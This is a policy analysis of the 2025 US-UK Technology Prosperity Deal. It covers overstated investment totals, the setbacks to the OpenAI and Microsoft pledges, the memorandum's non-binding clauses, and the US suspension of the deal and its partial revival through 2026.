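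None of this money is in the memorandum, but many readers would have thought it was. The Independent's *Trump tells tech bosses that AI is ‘taking over the world’* called the memorandum a "£150 billion" deal, and Fox Business' *Trump, Starmer sign $350 billion 'tech prosperity deal' in record-breaking investment plan* put it at $350 billion. Fox Business also reported that the agreement would create up to 2,500 American jobs and power 1.5 million homes. Those numbers match two companies' estimates for a single nuclear project at Hartlepool, in North East England.

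The White House had encouraged the confusion by counting the $350 billion among the deal's effects. Its examples included BP's energy spending in the Gulf of Mexico, which has little to do with AI, quantum computing or nuclear power.

### How much was new

The British government called the £150 billion new, but Reuters reported in *Trump’s visit yields record investment for UK* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) that the total combined new pledges with ones companies had already announced. The disagreement partly concerns Blackstone, which pledged £100 billion over ten years. Blackstone had already announced £10 billion of that for data centres, and the government said it had counted only the other £90 billion.

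The published amounts do not quite support this. The American pledges with a stated value total about £137 billion if Blackstone's is counted as £90 billion, and about £147 billion, much closer to the official total, if it is counted as £100 billion. Some pledges had no published value and could account for the difference.

Even Blackstone's £90 billion pledge may not have been entirely new. Hürriyet Daily News' *US firm Blackstone vows £90 bln UK investment as Trump visits* pointed out that the company had announced plans earlier in 2025 to invest $500 billion across Europe over ten years. The pledge equals about a quarter of that plan and may be the British share of it. Blackstone was also only "aiming" to invest the money, and an investment fund can meet such an aim by buying existing buildings and companies.

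Most of the £60 billion of government purchases continued existing spending. The British public sector already spent about £10 billion a year with American companies, or £50 billion over five years, and expected this to rise towards £12 billion a year. The increase over five years was therefore about £10 billion at most.

Some of the British investment in the United States was also not new. The new British commitments in the government's list add up to roughly $74 billion, or £54 billion. The total gets close to £70 billion only if it includes the $17.5 billion that Rothesay, a pensions insurer, had already invested there.

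Excluding Blackstone's pledge and £7 billion that BlackRock expected to invest for its clients, the American pledges with a stated value come to just under £40 billion. Microsoft accounts for more than half of this. The Daily Star's *US tech deals alongside Trump's UK visit* (2025) reports that half of Microsoft's money would go on cloud computing and AI. The rest was presumably for running its existing British business. If so, less than £30 billion was for new projects, about a fifth of the total the government advertised.

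The government expected only 7,600 jobs from the £150 billion, or about one for every £20 million. The next day Starmer gave a figure of 15,000, without explaining the increase.

### What became of the pledges

Most of the pledges run for several years, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept them. Two of the most prominent AI projects had problems within thirteen months.

| Company | Pledge in September 2025 | Later position |
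|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $30 billion (£22 billion) over four years, including a supercomputer with Nscale at Loughton, Essex | Left the Loughton project, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | To consider using up to 8,000 GPUs in Stargate UK, and perhaps 31,000 later | Paused, April 2026 |
| Nvidia | 120,000 GPUs, installed with partners | Both problems above affect planned sites |
| Nscale | Up to 60,000 of Nvidia's GPUs | Still committed to Loughton, without Microsoft |
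| Google | £5 billion over two years, with a data centre at Waltham Cross | Period ends in September 2027 |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion, including a data centre in Scotland | No deadline given |
| Salesforce | $2 billion (£1.4 billion) on top of an earlier $4 billion | Runs to 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | At least £1 billion, starting in Northamptonshire | No deadline given |
| BlackRock | £500 million for data centres | No deadline given |
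| Blackstone | £100 billion, including £10 billion for a data centre at Blyth | Runs to 2035 |

OpenAI had promised less than the publicity suggested. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, the company said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026. This committed it only to look into agreeing to use computing capacity that somebody else builds.

On 9 April 2026, just after that quarter ended, OpenAI said it was pausing the project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the project would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, and that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before an expected stock market listing. City AM's *Peter Kyle touts US opportunities as OpenAI pauses UK investment* adds that the company's regulatory concerns included the copyright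 rules for training AI.

Journalists described OpenAI's April announcement about Stargate UK differently. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* used a stronger verb than the company's "pause", and wrongly attributed the combined value of all the technology pledges to Stargate UK. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* put the company's word in quotation marks and raised the possibility that the pause would become permanent. "Pause" is the fairer word because OpenAI said it was still exploring the project, though it gave no date for resuming.

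Microsoft confirmed on 19 October 2026 that it had left the Loughton project, BNN Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). It had been due to lease computing capacity there from Nscale and was the site's only publicly announced customer, according to Collins's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (2026).

Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that Nscale remained committed to the site, although it would now have to wait until the 2030s for power from the grid. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) notes that Reuters gave no reason for Microsoft's withdrawal and that the company declined to comment, though the delay would be reason enough for a customer to leave. Leaving Loughton did not cancel the rest of Microsoft's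 $30 billion pledge.

The two setbacks cast doubt on about 54,000, or 45%, of Nvidia's 120,000 GPUs. Microsoft and Nscale had planned more than 23,000 for Loughton, and OpenAI might eventually have used 31,000.

Kyle kept citing the original figures. In spring 2026, after OpenAI's announcement, he told City AM that the technology partnership "has unleashed, or is unleashing" $300 billion of commercial activity, which the newspaper converted to £223 billion. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Brussels on 5 June that the deal had led to £300 billion of activity. He was proposing a similar agreement with the European Union, and said the American one had taken three months.

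The £300 billion figure is much more likely to be a mistake by Kyle or the report, with pounds in place of dollars, than a real increase. At City AM's exchange rate, £300 billion is about $400 billion, which would mean the total had grown by a third in a few weeks. Kyle had announced a total of $300 billion at Lancaster House on the night of the signing, when it consisted entirely of promises.

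## What the memorandum says, and how its non-binding form was tested up to December 2026

The two governments promise no money in the memorandum itself. Most of the full text, given in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, lists subjects on which the governments "intend to collaborate". Two short sections at the end cover when the arrangement takes effect and how ministers will oversee it.

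### Four areas of cooperation

The governments grouped their plans under AI, civil nuclear energy (including fusion), quantum technologies, and supporting subjects they called "Foundations for Frontier Innovation".

The nuclear plans are the most specific. Regulators would aim to review a reactor design within two years and license a site within one, and both countries would stop depending on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. In quantum technology, the governments planned a joint taskforce to benchmark quantum computers, a competition to find useful algorithms, and an exchange programme for industry. The supporting subjects are research security, 6G (the next generation of mobile networks), reliable timing signals for critical infrastructure, and private investment in advanced technologies. Semiconductors, which the British embassy had advertised on 13 September, have no heading of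 their own and appear only as chips and hardware for AI.

### The AI list

Research takes up the most space in the eight-item AI passage. American and British science agencies would set up joint "flagship" programmes applying AI to subjects such as biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion, and might share funding and computing time. They would also cooperate on automated laboratories, partly through an updated partnership between the British technology department and the US Department of Energy. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space missions, including missions to the Moon and Mars. Starmer had proposed a deeper space partnership in February, so the space item may be a reduced version of that proposal.

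Four items concern industry and government policy. The governments intended to promote "pro-innovation" AI policies, explore cooperation on secure infrastructure and hardware, train workers, and promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The export item applies equally to both countries, but American companies sell far more of that stack than British ones do. The item on "pro-innovation" policy names no law that either country should change. In the preamble, the governments praised each other's "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes". By December, American officials would find that praise awkward.

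The last item covers the partnership between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, which the governments wanted to advance "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would work towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and in standards for AI models, improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. Unlike the institutes' own 2024 memorandum, the item does not mention joint tests, though its wording would allow them.

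The AI passage does not use the word "safety", referring instead to "collective security" and "secure AI infrastructure". The drafters did use the word in the nuclear passage, where they supported the highest standards of "safety, security and non-proliferation". For AI, they followed the new names of the two institutes. This need not change the tests much, because help with weapons or cyber-attacks is a security risk under either name. Other risks, such as a model that its developers can't control, fall under the item only if "capabilities" covers them.

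### Section III and Section IV

In Section III, the governments state that the memorandum neither creates nor is intended to create legally binding obligations. Neither could therefore accuse the other of breaking international law by failing to act on it. They also state that it does not commit them to spend money, so the joint research programmes depend on later budget decisions. Existing agreements between the two countries remain unchanged, and cooperation must comply with national law and international obligations.

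The governments can change the memorandum by joint written decision. Either can end it by written notice, after which they expect to agree on an end date. If they can't agree, the default is 180 days after the notice is delivered.

The most important clause ties the memorandum to the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade deal of May 2025. The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" that deal. The governments did not define substantive progress, say who would judge it, or make clear whether the memorandum could stop being operative if the trade talks later went badly. A drafter who wanted a simple precondition would have written "once" or "after" rather than "alongside". The vagueness probably suited both governments, since Starmer could present the technology deal as done at Chequers while the Americans kept a reason to hold it back.

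Section IV sets deadlines that run from the date the memorandum becomes operative, not from the signing. Within six months, the governments intend to convene a working group of ministers to set priorities and oversee joint projects. Within twelve months, and every year after that, they intend to hold formal talks on progress. The first two deadlines fell on 18 March and 18 September 2026 if the memorandum became operative on the day it was signed, but they have not begun to run if it never became operative.

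### How the White House described the text

The White House press release of 18 September has firmer verbs than the memorandum.

| Subject | Memorandum | White House release |
|---|---|---|
| AI institutes | The governments intend to advance the institutes' partnership | The deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership |
| Research | They intend to establish joint flagship programmes among a long list of agencies | The deal "establishes" a flagship programme |
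| Russian nuclear fuel | They expect to work towards independence in both countries by the end of 2028 | The deal "commits the UK" to independence by then |

The difference on the AI institutes is mostly in tone. The research claim is more misleading, because readers of the release would have thought a programme existed, when the governments had only said they meant to create one and had committed no money.

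The White House changed the substance on Russian fuel by turning a shared aim into a British commitment, which it said would bring Britain into line with what American law already required. That may fairly reflect which country had more left to do, but Section III rules out the word "commits".

In the official American archive, the Office of the Federal Register more modestly catalogues the document as a statement by the two leaders on the memorandum (*Joint Statement Between President Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer*, 2025).

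### The telecommunications memorandum

On the day of the signing, the British technology department and the US telecommunications policy agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), announced a separate memorandum. It covers the security of communications supply chains and joint research on 6G, including software for AI-enabled networks, according to NTIA (2025). They also planned to keep working together in global standards organisations.

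Much of this repeats the 6G paragraph in the main memorandum. The agency's headline said the new document concerned the "implementation" of the Technology Prosperity Deal, so officials were already announcing plans to carry out an agreement that, under Section III, might not yet have been operative. Their joint statement does not mention the trade deal.

### The suspension

The United States suspended work on the Technology Prosperity Deal in the second week of December 2025, less than three months after signing it. British officials confirmed this to the Financial Times on 15 December, according to Reuters' *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025). The newspaper reported that the Trump administration wanted trade concessions outside technology.

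The timing was awkward for Kyle, who had been in Washington that week to advance the trade deal. The British government said he and his American counterparts had celebrated a recent agreement on medicines and would continue negotiating in the new year.

The New York Times, which first reported the suspension, listed American complaints about Britain's online safety rules, Digital Services Tax and food restrictions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The Financial Times also reported objections to rules on industrial goods. The Digital Services Tax raises around £800 million a year, according to ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*.

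On 16 December, Kratsios gave the official justification on X. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes him as invoking "Section III of the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal". According to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*, the United States hoped to resume work once Britain had made "substantial progress" on trade.

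His argument was sound for some of the complaints. The two governments had agreed in May to discuss product standards, and talks on steel had stalled, so he could reasonably say that the trade deal was unfinished. But Britain did not cause all of the delay, since the United States did not open its own beef quota until January 2026. Section III is also a weak basis for demands about the Digital Services Tax and the Online Safety Act, because the trade deal's only link to them was a promise of talks on digital trade.

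Section III provides for ending the memorandum but not for suspending it. If the United States had given formal notice on 16 December, the default period would have run until 14 June 2026. Kratsios spoke of resuming work instead, which put pressure on London immediately and left the document in place. Because the memorandum was not binding, he didn't need a legal justification, but citing Section III allowed him to present the suspension as something Starmer had agreed to in advance.

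The British government played down the news. On 16 December, Starmer's spokesman said it remained in "active conversations" with the Americans and was "confident of securing a deal", according to Nation.Cymru's *No 10 insists talks with US on tech deal ongoing* (2025). The second phrase was odd because Starmer had already signed the document in September. The spokesman rejected the suggestion that the signing had been performative and called it "a firm commitment". The next day the government said it looked forward to resuming work as quickly as possible, which is compatible with the spokesman's statement if the "active conversations" were about how to restart.

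### The restart and the change of prime minister

British ministers avoided the word "suspended". In January 2026, an MP asked whether the United States had suspended the deal. Narayan, the junior technology minister, did not answer directly, but his reply, published by Parallel Parliament, effectively confirmed it. He called the United States a close ally and looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership".

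On 25 February the Financial Times reported that the two governments had tentatively restarted work. Senior officials were discussing civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to Christy's report for Reuters, which could not immediately verify the story. The next day Narayan still spoke of discussions on "resuming work", but he now told MPs that these covered the "future governance and delivery timelines" of joint projects, as Parallel Parliament records. That detail supports the newspaper's account.

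Little progress was visible after that. An MP asked about the creation and membership of the ministerial working group. In his April answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament, Narayan again mentioned talks about governance and added that ministers had hosted senior Americans at a quantum meeting in London, but he no longer spoke of "resuming" work. When an MP asked again in May, Narayan replied on 5 June, citing "ministerial-level discussions" without saying that the group existed. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), a progress report from the same month, lists the deal among the year's achievements and credits it with having "kickstarted" £31 billion of investment. The entry does not mention the suspension.

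By August 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that before taking office he had indicated he would enforce technology regulation more strongly and drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism". Days before he took over, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

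The pressure continued anyway. In August the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes was "not a bluff", and *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) described the British response as a concession. The concession may have been small, since Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain would keep the tax until a global solution could replace it, which is roughly what British governments have said since 2020.

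In September, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that Britain's alignment with European Union rules was complicating efforts to expand the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026). In November, Britain and the EU agreed new deals on trade and youth movement, according to ABC News' *UK, EU agree deals on trade and youth movement, reshaping post-Brexit relationship* (2026). Those deals are unlikely to have pleased Greer, and under Section III, problems in the trade talks also cause problems for the memorandum.

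In late October Kirkwood called the technology deal's revival "partial" and its future uncertain, with efforts to settle the tax and online safety disputes still stalled. Neither government appears to have announced a full resumption or given notice to end the memorandum by early December 2026.

### Did the memorandum ever become operative?

Ministers gave no date in their answers to Parliament. In October 2025 Narayan told an MP that the working group was due within six months of the memorandum "becoming operative", but did not say whether that period had begun. In November he said that the technology and energy departments were working to "implement the deal" and towards convening the group. Parallel Parliament published both answers. The CBI, Britain's main business lobby group, told its members to expect the group by April 2026. Under the six-month deadline, that would mean the memorandum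 was operative by about October 2025.

Kratsios's appeal to Section III suggests the opposite. If trade progress had already brought the memorandum into operation, the section gave him no power to put it on hold. His argument works if the memorandum was not yet operative, or if "alongside" means that it operates only while the trade talks are advancing. The second reading is possible, but "becomes operative" seems to describe a single event.

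Officials most likely started work in the autumn of 2025 without either government ever declaring the memorandum operative. That would explain why people spoke of "implementing" and "resuming" it, and why a spokesman still hoped to secure a deal in December. It would also mean that nobody has clearly missed the deadlines in Section IV.

### Cooperation by other routes

The AI institutes could already work together under their 2024 agreement, and Section III leaves existing agreements untouched. The new memorandum added political support from an administration that had been sceptical of AI safety, and that support may have mattered more than anything in the item itself. It is unclear whether the suspension slowed their joint work.

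The fusion agreements of September 2026 have a closer connection to the memorandum. The two governments were due to sign them at a summit in London on 14 September, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). One sets up a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and the other is a joint statement on regulating fusion. Both subjects are in the memorandum's nuclear list, and the summit is probably the one officials were discussing in February. The department's summary links the event to a "golden age" nuclear deal and does not name the Technology Prosperity Deal. The agreements did not depend on the memorandum, since two laboratories can agree to share computing without one between their governments, but it may well have supplied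 the agenda.

Defence cooperation expanded separately. On 23 September, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a new partnership on AI and autonomous systems between the Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Defense. It covers the protection of critical infrastructure and systems that both countries' forces can use together. Burnham announced it around his first speech to the United Nations, along with a push for global AI rules that Trump rejects (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). So the two governments could start a new AI project while disagreeing about AI regulation and leaving their main technology agreement half-suspended.

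### Criticism of the bargain

Most critics have objected more to the investment around the deal than to its text. In ITPro's *'It's a strikingly unequal partnership'*, John Bates, chief executive of the software company SER Group, warns that Britain could become "little more than an outsourcing hub" for Nvidia and the big American cloud companies. Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology company UST, says, "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard." He expects British businesses to get advanced computing much sooner than they otherwise would, but thinks they risk becoming locked in to American suppliers.

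Jim Piazza of the IT services company Ensono is more hopeful, and argues that shared standards would make it easier for companies to show that their products comply and to find customers in both countries. This is a better argument for the memorandum than any investment total, because the governments planned joint work on standards. The CBI also welcomed the deal as a vote of confidence in Britain's future.

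Kirkwood asks whether, to revive the deal, the British government will give up powers to regulate technology companies in return for closer ties whose benefits to Britain are doubtful. The September text did not require this. Britain took on no legal duty and changed no law, but it accepted a clause that let Washington hold back technology cooperation during a trade dispute. Britain could in principle use the clause in the same way, although it was the side that kept asking to resume.

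The main argument for a flexible form is speed, which Kyle stressed when he recommended a similar deal to the European Union. A treaty would have had to go through the Senate and Parliament, a demanding process for a list of research projects. The informal form also limited the damage from the December suspension, which broke no obligation. Britain therefore had no breach to respond to and could keep working with American agencies on fusion and defence.

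A memorandum of understanding does not have to include a trade clause, as this one does. Without the clause, the United States could still have stopped work in December, but Kratsios would have had to explain why a dispute over food and taxes should hold up research on cancer and fusion.
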